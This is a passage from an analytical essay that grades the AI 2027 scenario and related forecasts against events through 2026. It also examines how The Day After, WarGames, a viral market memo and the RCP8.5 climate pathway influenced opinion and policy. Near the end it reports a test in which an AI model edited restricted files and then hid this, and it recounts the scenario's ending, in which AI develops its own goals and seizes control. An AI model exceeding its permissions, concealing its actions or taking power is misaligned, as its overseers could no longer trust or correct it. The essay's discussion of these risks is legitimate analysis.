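Some of the predictions without numbers were easy to get right. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that the scenario's account of how companies train models to follow written rules was already true in April 2025. They called "MechaHitler", an episode in which a chatbot produced extreme statements in public, a potential counterexample. They had predicted no more incidents that severe, but a footnote excluded those that users had provoked, and users had partly provoked this one.

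In July 2026 they raised the overall pace to about 75%. A month later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. By then they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 as out of date. Dropping them makes sense for tracking current progress, but it also removed one of the worst misses from the average, so some of the increase may not reflect faster progress.

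Their August review lists several failures. In the scenario, China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, but the authors had seen no sign of this. The scenario's OpenBrain can also keep out criminal hackers and disgruntled employees by then, and the authors doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same. Their largest error was expecting people to care more about AI, since the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase. They did better on the gap between the best Chinese and American models, which they had put at about six months and was about four by one index.

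### Checks by other people

About a year after publication, a tracker of 53 predictions from the scenario listed 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track and 4 as behind. The other 22 were either still emerging or not yet testable. The confirmed, ahead-of-schedule and on-track predictions made up 51% of the total, or 87% of the 31 that had a clear verdict. The person who runs the tracker has no connection with the authors, but chose the predictions, approves each verdict and hopes the results will create a sense of urgency about safety.

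According to the tracker, most predictions about AI's abilities were behind schedule, while those about security and government were ahead of schedule. The tracker and the authors' list of failures cover different predictions, which is why they seem to conflict. AI became good at hacking sooner than expected, while companies' defences improved more slowly.

The forecasting company FutureSearch is only partly an outsider, because it contributed to the original timeline forecast as the most sceptical participant. Its *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes many parallels between the story and events. In the scenario, an AI that learns to write code also becomes a good hacker. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws. This ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic limited access to the model to about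 40 organisations, much as the fictional company OpenBrain keeps a model to itself in January 2027.

Other parallels are looser. In the scenario, OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses employees who sympathise with AI safety. FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of its demands. A judge later blocked the label. Both cases involve people in trouble over safety, but OpenBrain is a company purging its own staff, while the Pentagon was punishing a company. A long story has so many details that a reader looking for resemblances afterwards will probably find some. FutureSearch concedes that it could not measure how many details were right. It moved its own median date for superhuman coders only from 2032 to 2031.

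A grade of 70% or 90% is more informative when compared with other forecasters' results. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, as was Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By this comparison, Kokotajlo and his co-authors were unusual in expecting too much progress, though their error was probably not unusually large.

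### The end of 2026 in the story and in fact

The scenario's chapter for late 2026 is mostly about the economy and government. OpenBrain releases a much cheaper model, junior software engineers struggle to find work, and the Defense Department starts to contract directly with OpenBrain. In reality, a similar contract came earlier, when Anthropic signed a $200 million deal with the Pentagon in July 2025. The scenario does not include the later quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon, but OpenAI then expanded its own Pentagon contract, which is closer to what the scenario describes.

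The plot depends most on how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, OpenBrain's software research goes 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 as it would without AI. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

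If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would take 74% as long, making it 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller because supervising the AI takes time, or larger because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a more direct estimate. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the extra speed to AI.

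From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put progress five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's figure of 1.9 covers only software research, while overall progress also depends on computing power. If each normally supplies half of all progress and AI speeds up only the research, then research has to go 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and 2.4 is above the scenario's 1.9.

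The five-month lead depends on an uncertain estimate, though. Lorica reports that METR's central estimate of a twofold acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if the analysis includes other companies' models. If 80% of that smaller acceleration comes from AI, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast and research, on the same assumptions, only about 1.6 times as fast, which would put events behind the scenario.

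The public also cannot examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the report to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic's own incentives are unclear. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company told prospective shareholders it might soon meet its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors may welcome evidence of acceleration, but it also supports the call by Anthropic's chief executive for slower development.

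The other predictions for the end of 2026 were yearly revenue of $55 billion for the leading company, a value of $2.5 trillion, and a time horizon of about three working weeks. The revenue prediction looks achievable. In spring 2026, reports put Anthropic's revenue at $19 billion to $20 billion a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* predicted fivefold to sevenfold growth a year. Even at fivefold growth, revenue would pass $60 billion nine months later, though this is only a projection.

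### The model behind the date

The scenario's timing rested partly on a computer model of when superhuman coders would arrive. Superhuman coders are AI systems that can do any coding task the best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. In mid-2025 a computational physicist who had read the model's code published a long critique of the model.

The main objection concerned one of the model's two curves for the time horizon, to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the weight. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and takes 4.5 months to double, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings therefore take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on. Added together, infinitely many of them take only

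4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length on the same day, less than four years after the start, whether the AI can initially do a billionth of a second's work or a week's. When someone changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for superhuman coders was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The forecasters had also treated the 10% figure as certain, even though it has a large effect on the result. The physicist added that parts of the written explanation misdescribed the code.

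Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted some of its points and revised the model, but still disagreed about the method. Releasing models sooner after training makes progress look faster than it is, so he also agreed to withdraw the team's argument that companies' shorter release delays supported an accelerating trend.

In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced the model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because of its assumption that AI would speed up research less before that point. In August 2026 Lifland recalled never having fully trusted the old model. Its median for superhuman coders was December 2028, but Lifland's personal median was 2030, to allow for undiscovered mistakes.

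The authors' dates moved out during 2025 and back in 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Rapid AI-driven progress (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | Full automation of coding | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Full automation of coding | Mid-2028 | About mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Full automation of coding | November 2027 | January 2030 |
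| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because their milestones differ. A superhuman AI researcher, which could replace a company's whole human research staff, is harder to build than an automated coder, so the last change is larger than it looks. In August the authors also clarified that their dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. They had been inconsistent about this before.

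AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced the first move back towards earlier dates. FutureSearch reports that the time horizon was by then doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and that a new Claude model had impressed Kokotajlo. METR's report was the main reason for the change in November. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of the new forecasting model, the chance of an acceleration that large by then was less than 4%.

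The physicist was right that the old model gave little support to its dates. But the better model that replaced it seems to have been wrong in the opposite direction, so a sound objection to a forecaster's reasoning does not show whether the forecast will be too early or too late. It is a good sign that the authors have moved their dates both earlier and later. If the dates had only moved later, readers could have added a year or two to each new one. Still, median forecasts that shift by two years or more within months are too unstable to justify planning around a single date.

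The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who also worries about advanced AI, thought the November change went in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warned against plans whose success depends on whether one arrives that year.

### *What 2026 Looks Like* and *Situational Awareness*

Kokotajlo's reputation comes largely from *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Collier (2026) reviewed it with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

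| Prediction in 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI revenue covers training costs of over $100 million in 2023 | Correct |
| America and China clash over chip restrictions in 2024 | They did so in 2022 |
| The chip shortage eases in 2024 | It continued |
| AI propaganda spreads, and political camps move to separate technology by 2026 | Mostly wrong |
| AI systems work for longer and in teams before answering, in 2025 | Correct |
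| They learn this partly by playing games such as Diplomacy | Wrong |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots in 2026 | Correct, but too low |
| AI assistants become practical in 2026 | Correct |

Few people predicted this much in 2021. Collier, an editor at *Asterisk* magazine, called the essay frighteningly accurate, while Kokotajlo thought he had been lucky with some of the exact years. Several of the correct predictions follow from one idea, that models trained to predict text would keep improving and become useful, so they are not all separate successes. Kokotajlo foresaw the technology better than society's response to it, as Lovins and Greenpeace did with energy.

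The essay is also famous partly because its predictions turned out well. *AI 2027* is a fairer test of his skill because it had a large audience before anyone knew how its predictions would turn out.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that human-level AI was strikingly plausible by 2027 and that the US government would take over its development. A scorecard two years later rated three of eight major predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The three on track were about AI's performance at office work, progress in computing power and algorithms, and investment, which had exceeded his expectations. Revenue was behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched.

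His clear mistake was to predict that freely available models would fade while American companies' secret methods gave them a lasting lead. By mid-2026, Chinese models that anyone could download were only about three to six months behind. Defenders reply that the best models are still secret. But much of his policy advice, such as guarding algorithms as state secrets, assumed that secrecy would keep rivals well behind. The scorecard's author used AI to research the verdicts and promotes a website that hosts the scorecard, so readers should check the verdicts themselves.

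Aschenbrenner also founded an investment fund focused on advanced AI, so he gains if others come to believe in rapid progress. He loses money if he is badly wrong, which is some evidence that he is sincere. But the fund's profits are poor evidence for the essay's larger claims, because shares in chip makers can rise when companies build data centres, whether or not those data centres ever produce superintelligence.

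### Forecast or advocacy

Some readers regard *AI 2027* as policy advocacy, whatever its authors intended, and not all of them mean this as a criticism. They point to its structure, in which a green button leads to a good ending and a red one to a bad ending, with the technical research on separate pages. In the good ending, the White House centralises computing power and brings in outside oversight, which gives officials who read it a model to follow.

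The authors write that they aimed for accuracy and recommend neither ending as a whole. According to the AI Futures Project, they also planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. In a discussion on the project's blog, Kokotajlo ranked being correct as the team's first priority, explaining the ideas to a wide audience second, and reaching powerful groups perhaps third. When a reader urged him to found an advocacy organisation, he replied that others were doing that work and would probably do it better.

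The evidence about the authors' aim is mixed. They hoped to start a conversation about how to steer towards a better future, which is a broad political purpose. But during 2025 they also published later forecast dates, which weakened the case for urgent action. They would have had little reason to do that if they cared only about a policy. The 2025 scenario seems to be a sincere forecast in a form that favours one side of a policy debate.

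In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier and, in the same post, called for a pause in frontier AI development. They wrote that they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that the modelling might contain errors. Those calculations need closer checking than the February grades, because the group now wants a particular decision and had less time to find mistakes.

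### Turning a story into questions

Readers can grade a scenario themselves instead of relying on its authors' grades. Before the predicted dates arrive, they can pick claims and turn each into a question with a deadline, a threshold and someone who can settle the answer. The table does this for three claims in *AI 2027*.

| Claim | Question | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The leading AI company is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026 | On 31 December 2026, does the latest share price or funding round value any company that lives mainly from its own AI models at $2.5 trillion or more? | Prices also reflect investors' mood |
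| China steals a leading American model in February 2027 | By 28 February 2027, has the US government or the company publicly accused a group linked to China of stealing the model's full weights? | The theft could stay secret |
| Superhuman coders arrive in March 2027 | By 31 March 2027, has an outside evaluator with access to a leading company reported that its AI matches the best engineers on every kind of coding task? | No evaluator may have looked by then |

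The reader should then write down how likely a "yes" is if the scenario is broadly right, and how likely it is otherwise. If the answers for the valuation are 60% and 20%, a "yes" would triple the odds in favour of the scenario and a "no" would halve them. For the theft, the answers might be 10% and 3%, because governments and companies often keep thefts quiet. A "no" would then leave the odds almost unchanged, so sceptics could not fairly count it as a failure.

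Claims about the distant future need checkpoints. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes Anthropic's loose prediction about "powerful AI", defines it precisely enough to prove wrong, and works out what progress before 2027 would have to look like if the prediction were on course. Redwood Research gave the prediction about a 6% chance. Anyone who disagreed could point to the checkpoint where they expected something different, without waiting for the final date.

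### Why early hits do not confirm the ending

Nearly all the predictions that have come true so far concern how fast AI improves and how much money it earns. The race ending also requires that an AI develops its own goals, that its makers fail to correct them, and that it then gains control of armies and factories. Fast progress makes that ending only somewhat more likely.

Suppose a reader initially assigns a 60% chance to slow AI progress, 30% to fast progress with people keeping control, and 10% to fast progress that ends in disaster. Suppose also that the early predictions had a 20% chance of coming true if progress was slow and an 80% chance if it was fast, whatever the ending.

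| Possibility | Before the early hits | After the early hits |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 60% | 27% |
| Fast progress, people keep control | 30% | 55% |
| Fast progress, disaster | 10% | 18% |

The early hits matter because they almost double the chance of disaster. But the good outcome is still three times as likely as disaster, because the predictions about speed and revenue are equally likely to come true in both fast futures. However many of them come true, the chance of disaster in this example can't rise above 25%.

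To tell the fast futures apart, a reader needs evidence that is more common in one than in the other, such as tests of whether AI systems hide what they are doing and whether their makers notice. FutureSearch describes a test in which Claude Mythos Preview found a way to edit restricted files and then hid what it had done. That behaviour is a reason to worry about the race ending. However, Anthropic's researchers caught and reported it, as OpenBrain's safety team does before the story splits, so the incident alone does not show which branch is more likely.

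## Effects on policymakers, markets and public opinion

A scenario can change what people do whether or not it comes true. Its author and its critics may both overstate this influence, since the author wants to have had an effect and the critics want grounds for complaint. A good case for influence must show who read or saw the story, what changed afterwards, and why the change should be attributed to the story rather than to other events in the same weeks. Audience figures are usually easy to find, but the evidence that the story caused the change is often little more than the fact that the change came soon after it.

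### *The Day After*

The American network ABC broadcast a film about a nuclear attack on the region around Kansas City on 20 November 1983. *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, with 62% of the television sets in use tuned to the film. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) puts it at over 80 million. By either estimate, few scenarios have reached so many people at once.

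The film's makers called it apolitical, but a week before the broadcast its screenwriter, Edward Hume, said he would like people to start questioning the value of defending the country with nuclear weapons. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze and the White House both expected the film to change people's minds. The campaigners obtained advance copies and organised viewing parties, and the White House gave reporters an 18-page booklet on President Reagan's commitment to peace.

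The film hardly changed viewers' opinions on policy. Television Quarterly (1984) reviewed polls for the Washington Post, Time magazine and George Washington University, and reported no significant change in how viewers saw the threat of nuclear war or their chances of surviving one. In Kansas City, 52% of the viewers surveyed supported American nuclear policy before the film and 49% afterwards, while the share who would vote to re-elect Reagan rose from 44% to 47%. In a local poll, both three-point changes could easily be due to chance.

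Crossen and colleagues ran national telephone surveys just before and after the broadcast, on the same evening. They found no shift in views on armaments or nuclear war, but people rallied to Reagan, which nobody had predicted. Because only a few hours separated the two surveys, other news can hardly explain the difference. But weeks of publicity had already reached the people interviewed before the film, so the surveys could not measure any effect of the controversy.

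Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, started earlier, surveying households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and came to a different conclusion. By the second survey, people rated their chances of survival lower and felt less able to help prevent a war, but were more likely to intend to act against nuclear weapons. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed to the publicity. Other news, such as the new American missiles due to arrive in Europe, could also have caused them, and nobody in the country could have served as an unaffected comparison group.

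The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the polls asked mainly about government policy, while Schofield and Pavelchak asked mainly about feelings and intentions. A frightened viewer still had to decide which policy the fear justified. Secretary of State George Shultz appeared on ABC straight after the film and argued that it showed why America needed its deterrent, while campaigners argued that it showed the need for a freeze. Overpeck describes a news programme's interviews with two politically active families. The family that favoured deterrence called the film propaganda, and the one that favoured a freeze called it a slap in the face to the complacent.

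Longer trends also make the film's effect harder to judge. Overpeck mentions a poll in which more people thought nuclear war unlikely after the film than before it. But according to Powell, who studied surveys from the 1980s, Americans' expectations of nuclear war had peaked in 1982 and were already falling.

Reagan watched a tape of the film at Camp David on 10 October, almost six weeks before it was broadcast. In *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) wrote that it "left me greatly depressed" and concluded that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". People often quote the first remark as proof that the film turned him towards disarmament, but the conclusion he drew was in line with his existing policy of deterrence.

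Overpeck finds no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy, and the missiles went to Europe as planned. But Reagan became more conciliatory towards Moscow from that autumn. An academic interviewed in The Open University's *The Day After 40 years on* calls the film one factor among many in this shift and thinks it is an exaggeration to say the film changed the course of the Cold War. The other factors include a NATO exercise in November 1983 that the Soviet military nearly mistook for a first strike, and the arrival of Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The diary is good evidence of how Reagan felt that morning, but it can't show what he would have done without the film.

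### *WarGames* and the computer directive

Another film Reagan saw in 1983 is much more likely to have affected policy. In *WarGames*, a teenager breaks into a military computer by telephone, thinks he has found a new game, and almost starts a nuclear war. Kaplan reports in *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber warfare, that Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June. Four days later he described the plot to a room of cabinet members, generals and legislators, and asked General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought.

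Kaplan traces a string of memos, studies and meetings from that question to a presidential directive on computer security, NSDD-145, which Reagan signed on 17 September 1984. The viewer is known by name, he asked his question in front of witnesses, and the person he asked replied.

Specialists already knew about the danger. In April 1967 Willis Ware, who headed RAND's computer science department, published a paper warning that anyone who got into one part of a shared network could roam through the rest. The warning concerned ARPANET, a military research network, whose chief scientist begged not to have a security requirement added. Years later the screenwriters of *WarGames* asked Ware whether their plot was believable. He told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home at weekends. A president thus heard a version of Ware's warning from a film, sixteen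 years after Ware had published it.

A similar directive might have been issued without the film. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the directive's text, replaced an earlier directive on protecting telecommunications. It gives the spread of microelectronics and spying by foreign nations as its reasons, and its public part does not mention the film. Officials who already worried about these threats might eventually have got a new policy signed. The film's most likely effect was to bring the decision forward and get a president interested in it.

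The film does even less to explain what the directive ordered. The directive's main author was Donald Latham, the Pentagon official to whom Vessey had taken the question, according to Kaplan (2016). Latham had once worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the directive put the NSA in charge of securing the nation's computers, including private ones. The film's story about a teenager and a telephone did not call for that arrangement. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, objected to giving a spy agency such a role at home and got a law passed to override the directive. The alarmed president had received a remedy from people who already had one in mind, much as Shell's warning to Heath came with advice that suited Shell. Computer security then dropped out of high-level politics for about a dozen years.

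### Citrini's crisis of 2028

A scenario's effect on investors should be easier to see, because share prices respond within minutes. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". James van Geelen, Citrini's chief executive, and Alap Shah wrote it. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* describes Shah as an AI entrepreneur and investor.

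*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* takes the form of a memo from June 2028. In the scenario, companies have replaced office workers with AI, the workers have stopped spending, and loans have gone bad across the financial system. Fortune (2026) reports that the scenario includes a 38% fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and unemployment of 10.2%. The preface, which OODA Loop reprints, describes the piece as "a scenario, not a prediction", written in the hope that it will leave readers better prepared for unlikely disasters.

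The long memo about private credit had tens of millions of views on the social network X by the time markets opened the next morning, according to Gouws (2026) in *Technology is rain*. The newsletter writer Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reports 16 million readers on X. A view usually means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, so far fewer people may have read the memo.

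The table shows some of the falls that Monday. The first four figures come from Invezz's *Citrini's thought exercise on AI sparks selloff in Visa, DoorDash, others*, and the last two from Linas.

| Company | Business | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Payments | Nearly 4.5% by early afternoon |
| Mastercard | Payments | 6.3% by early afternoon |
| ServiceNow | Business software | About 4% by early afternoon |
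| DoorDash | Food delivery | About 7% by early afternoon |
| KKR | Private investment | 9% |
| IBM | Computing | Nearly 13% |

IBM's shares fell the most, but their fall is the weakest evidence of the Citrini essay's influence because investors could have sold them in response to other news. The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026) reports that it was IBM's worst day since 2000, but also that Anthropic had announced that its AI tools could handle Cobol, an old programming language at the core of IBM's legacy business.

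Software shares had also been falling for some time. Earlier that month, another viral essay, Matt Shumer's "Something Big Is Happening", had unsettled investors, although Advisor Perspectives' *AI Panic Ignores Important Evidence* (2026) found no hard data on job losses in the 4,783-word essay. Van Geelen told Oninvest that his own essay had reached investors who were already worried. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) cautiously suggested that the market dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work ...".

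DoorDash and the card companies are better evidence, because the essay used them as examples and the Cobol announcement did not concern them. A careful test would compare them with similar companies that the essay did not mention. If DoorDash fell 7% and other delivery companies fell 3% on average, the extra four percentage points would be a fair estimate of the effect of being named. The remaining three could reflect the essay's general theme or the nervousness that preceded it.

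According to Oninvest, Citrini did not take short positions, which pay off when a share price drops, in ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express, another company in the essay. Its portfolio included Nvidia, Alphabet and other technology companies, and van Geelen said it was not designed for a financial crisis. This makes it unlikely that the authors simply bet on a fall and published the essay to cause one, though the assurance comes from Citrini and covers neither every share that fell nor Shah's own investments. Citrini's holdings in chip makers could also gain if the essay convinced readers that AI will soon replace office workers, and the attention is very valuable to a little-known firm that sells research.

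In the best-known rebuttal, the large trading firm Citadel Securities used current economic data to argue that no such collapse was under way. The firm has interests in financial markets too, but anyone can check the data. Linas objected that the scenario requires the economy to change at 10 to 12 times the pace of any historical precedent while everything that might soften the damage fails at once.

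In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compares the episode with Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion. He writes that thousands of Americans panicked, but historians have argued that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic.

### *AI 2027* in Washington

Vice President JD Vance is the best-documented reader of *AI 2027* in government. In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat, a New York Times columnist who had interviewed Kokotajlo, that he had read the paper by Douthat's guest. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

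Vance's interview shows that he read *AI 2027*, but any change that followed is much harder to find. Three months before the interview, and before the scenario came out, he had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. Two months after the interview, the administration published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race". If the scenario made him more worried, it did not visibly slow the administration's AI policy. His answer in the interview also concerned the race with China more than AI that deceives its makers, although *AI 2027* includes both.

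Online videos retelling *AI 2027* have drawn millions of views, so many people who talk about the scenario have probably never read it. Its reach is therefore larger and harder to measure than its readership.

Claims about influence on Congress and foreign governments need the same care. A legislator's mention of the scenario at a hearing shows that someone in the office knows of it, not that it influenced anyone. Better evidence would be a bill adopting a proposal first made in *AI 2027*, or a record of an official changing position after reading it. But the authors' organisation also planned briefings and exercises for officials, so a change of mind could be due to those rather than the text. New AI systems were also appearing every few months, and any of them might have alarmed a legislator on its own.

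### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

The climate scenario RCP8.5 was read mostly by experts. It is one of four pathways that researchers prepared around 2011 so that climate modellers could use the same assumptions. The number refers to the extra heating of the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. The scenario assumes a large population, slow technical progress and heavy coal use. Its developers placed it near the top of the range of published scenarios without climate policy, so they did not intend it as the most likely future.

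RCP8.5 came to be called "business as usual" largely because the other three pathways all assumed some effort to limit emissions. Researchers comparing a world with climate policy to one without had only RCP8.5 for the second, and people easily came to treat "no climate policy" as "where we are heading". Modellers also had a good technical reason to prefer it, since strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variations in the weather. Thousands of papers used it, and press reports then presented the results as the expected future.

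In January 2020 the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to call RCP8.5 "business as usual". The pathway would require the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century, and they thought existing policies pointed to about 3°C of warming, well below what RCP8.5 implies. They did not object to studying it as a worst case.

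Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway later that year. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within 1% of it, and argued that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century. Critics replied that the four pathways had barely separated by 2020, so a close match up to then is weak evidence about 2100. This is the mistake of treating a scenario's early accuracy as confirmation of its ending. The defence is stronger in arguing that thawing ground or dying forests could release more carbon than expected, so high concentrations of greenhouse gases are possible even if people burn less coal.

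Expert opinion has since moved towards the critics. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, described the likelihood of such high emissions as low. The researchers who designed scenarios for the next generation of climate models went further and called such emissions implausible, citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions trends.

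The effect on governments is harder to document than the effect on research, where authors name the pathway they used. Some governments may have acted more firmly because they saw frightening projections, but many also had other reasons to act, such as cheaper solar panels, worries about air pollution or voters who already cared about the climate.

### Warnings that defeat or fulfil themselves

Could RCP8.5 have failed as a forecast because people heeded it? A self-defeating warning causes the action that prevents the event. Suppose the river town has a 40% chance of a flood over ten years if the council does nothing and 5% if it strengthens the wall. Before the flood story appears, there is a 10% chance that the council will act. The overall chance of a flood is

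0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 40% = 36.5%.

If the story raises the chance of action to 80%, the chance of a flood falls to

0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%.

An author who published a 36.5% forecast would probably look like an alarmist ten years later, even though the forecast was right at the time. Authors can avoid this by publishing the 40% and 5% forecasts separately and naming the action that determines which one applies. Readers can then score that forecast.

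Anyone whose forecast failed can use the same reasoning as an excuse. Someone who claims that their warning worked should be able to point to a person who acted on it in time and in a way that could have made the difference. Towns that ignored the warning provide a further check. If twenty towns on similar stretches of river got the same warning, only ten raised their walls, and the water stayed low at all twenty, then the walls did not prevent a flood. The excuse only partly applies to RCP8.5. Policies did help make renewables cheap, but the pathway started near the top of the range, so emissions would probably have fallen short of it anyway.

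A story can also be self-fulfilling, meaning that belief in it helps to bring it about. The standard example is a bank run, in which a false rumour that a bank will fail leads people to withdraw their money until it does. Mark Zandi, the chief economist of Moody's Analytics, described a similar danger for shares in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted just after the Citrini selloff. He warned that when speculation drives markets, "causality is reversed", and falling prices threaten an already vulnerable economy.

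Investor panic could make only part of Citrini's scenario come true. It could cause a recession, but it could not make AI capable of replacing most office workers. Anyone judging the essay after a slump in 2028 would therefore need to check whether panic or AI replacing office workers had caused it.

Critics make the more serious charge that stories of an AI race speed up the race. A simple game shows when this could be true. Two governments each choose to slow down or to race, and the table gives the value of each outcome to one of them, in invented units.

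| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We slow down | 4 | 0 |
| We race | 3 | 2 |

If the chance that the rival slows down is *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Suppose both governments initially put *p* at 70%, so both slow down. Then officials on each side read a gripping story in which the rival steals secrets and races ahead, and they lower their estimates to 50%. Both governments now race, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that the story was right.

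The result depends on the payoffs and on how much of the story the governments believe. If racing against a cautious rival were worth 5 instead of 3, both governments would race whatever they had read. *AI 2027* describes a China that races, but also a race that kills nearly everyone, whoever is ahead. If both outcomes in the right-hand column were equally catastrophic, a government would lose nothing by slowing down when its rival raced, and would gain if the rival slowed too. A reader who believes the rival will race has a reason to race harder, unless they also believe the race would be catastrophic, which gives them a reason to look for an agreement.

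In his answer to Douthat, Vance sounds more like the first kind of reader. But his answer is weak evidence that *AI 2027* sped anything up, because American officials had been talking about a race with China, and restricting its access to chips, for years before the scenario appeared. To support the charge, critics would need to show that someone who had been willing to slow down became less willing after reading the scenario.

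### What people discuss, and what they leave out

The best argument for vivid scenarios is that they get people talking about dangers that nobody in power was discussing. Ware's paper had been available to the Pentagon since 1967, but Reagan asked about the danger only after seeing a film. Experts sometimes can't get a hearing because the danger sounds absurd when described in a sentence, and a story lets an official raise it without seeming foolish. Some of the legislators listening to Reagan hid smiles until Vessey reported back.

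*The Day After* supports a weaker version of this argument, since nuclear war was already widely discussed in 1983 and as many as eight in ten Americans had supported a nuclear freeze the year before. Still, ABC followed the film with a live debate among former officials, the astronomer Carl Sagan and others, which also drew a very large audience. Several people in the studio had taken notes for their questions. Overpeck argues that involving ordinary people in such a discussion matters even if it doesn't change their opinions. That seems right, but campaigners and officials had both hoped for more than discussion.

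One objection to scenario narratives is that people end up discussing the story's version of the problem. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained that *The Day After* showed what a nuclear war would be like but ignored the more important question of how to prevent one. He was defending the administration, but his point is fair. The film showed in detail what would happen to a Kansas farm and almost nothing about the decisions that led to the war. After the Citrini essay, investors argued over whether AI would destroy the economy by 2028 and paid less attention to slower, more ordinary possibilities, such as a decade of weak hiring. RCP8.5 took up attention that researchers might have given to the middle of the range, where most of them now expect the climate to end up. Debates about *AI 2027* tend to focus on whether a committee will press on or slow down, so someone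 who expects AI to leave power with a few companies, without any rebellion or rescue, has to change the subject to discuss that outcome.

One successful story can also draw attention away from another. In March 1983, eight months before *The Day After*, NBC broadcast *Special Bulletin*, a film about a radical group that builds an atomic bomb and threatens to set it off in the harbour of Charleston, South Carolina. Mel Friedman, a reviewer for *Television Quarterly*, thought *Special Bulletin* was the better film, but none of the more than one hundred articles he had read about *The Day After* mentioned it.
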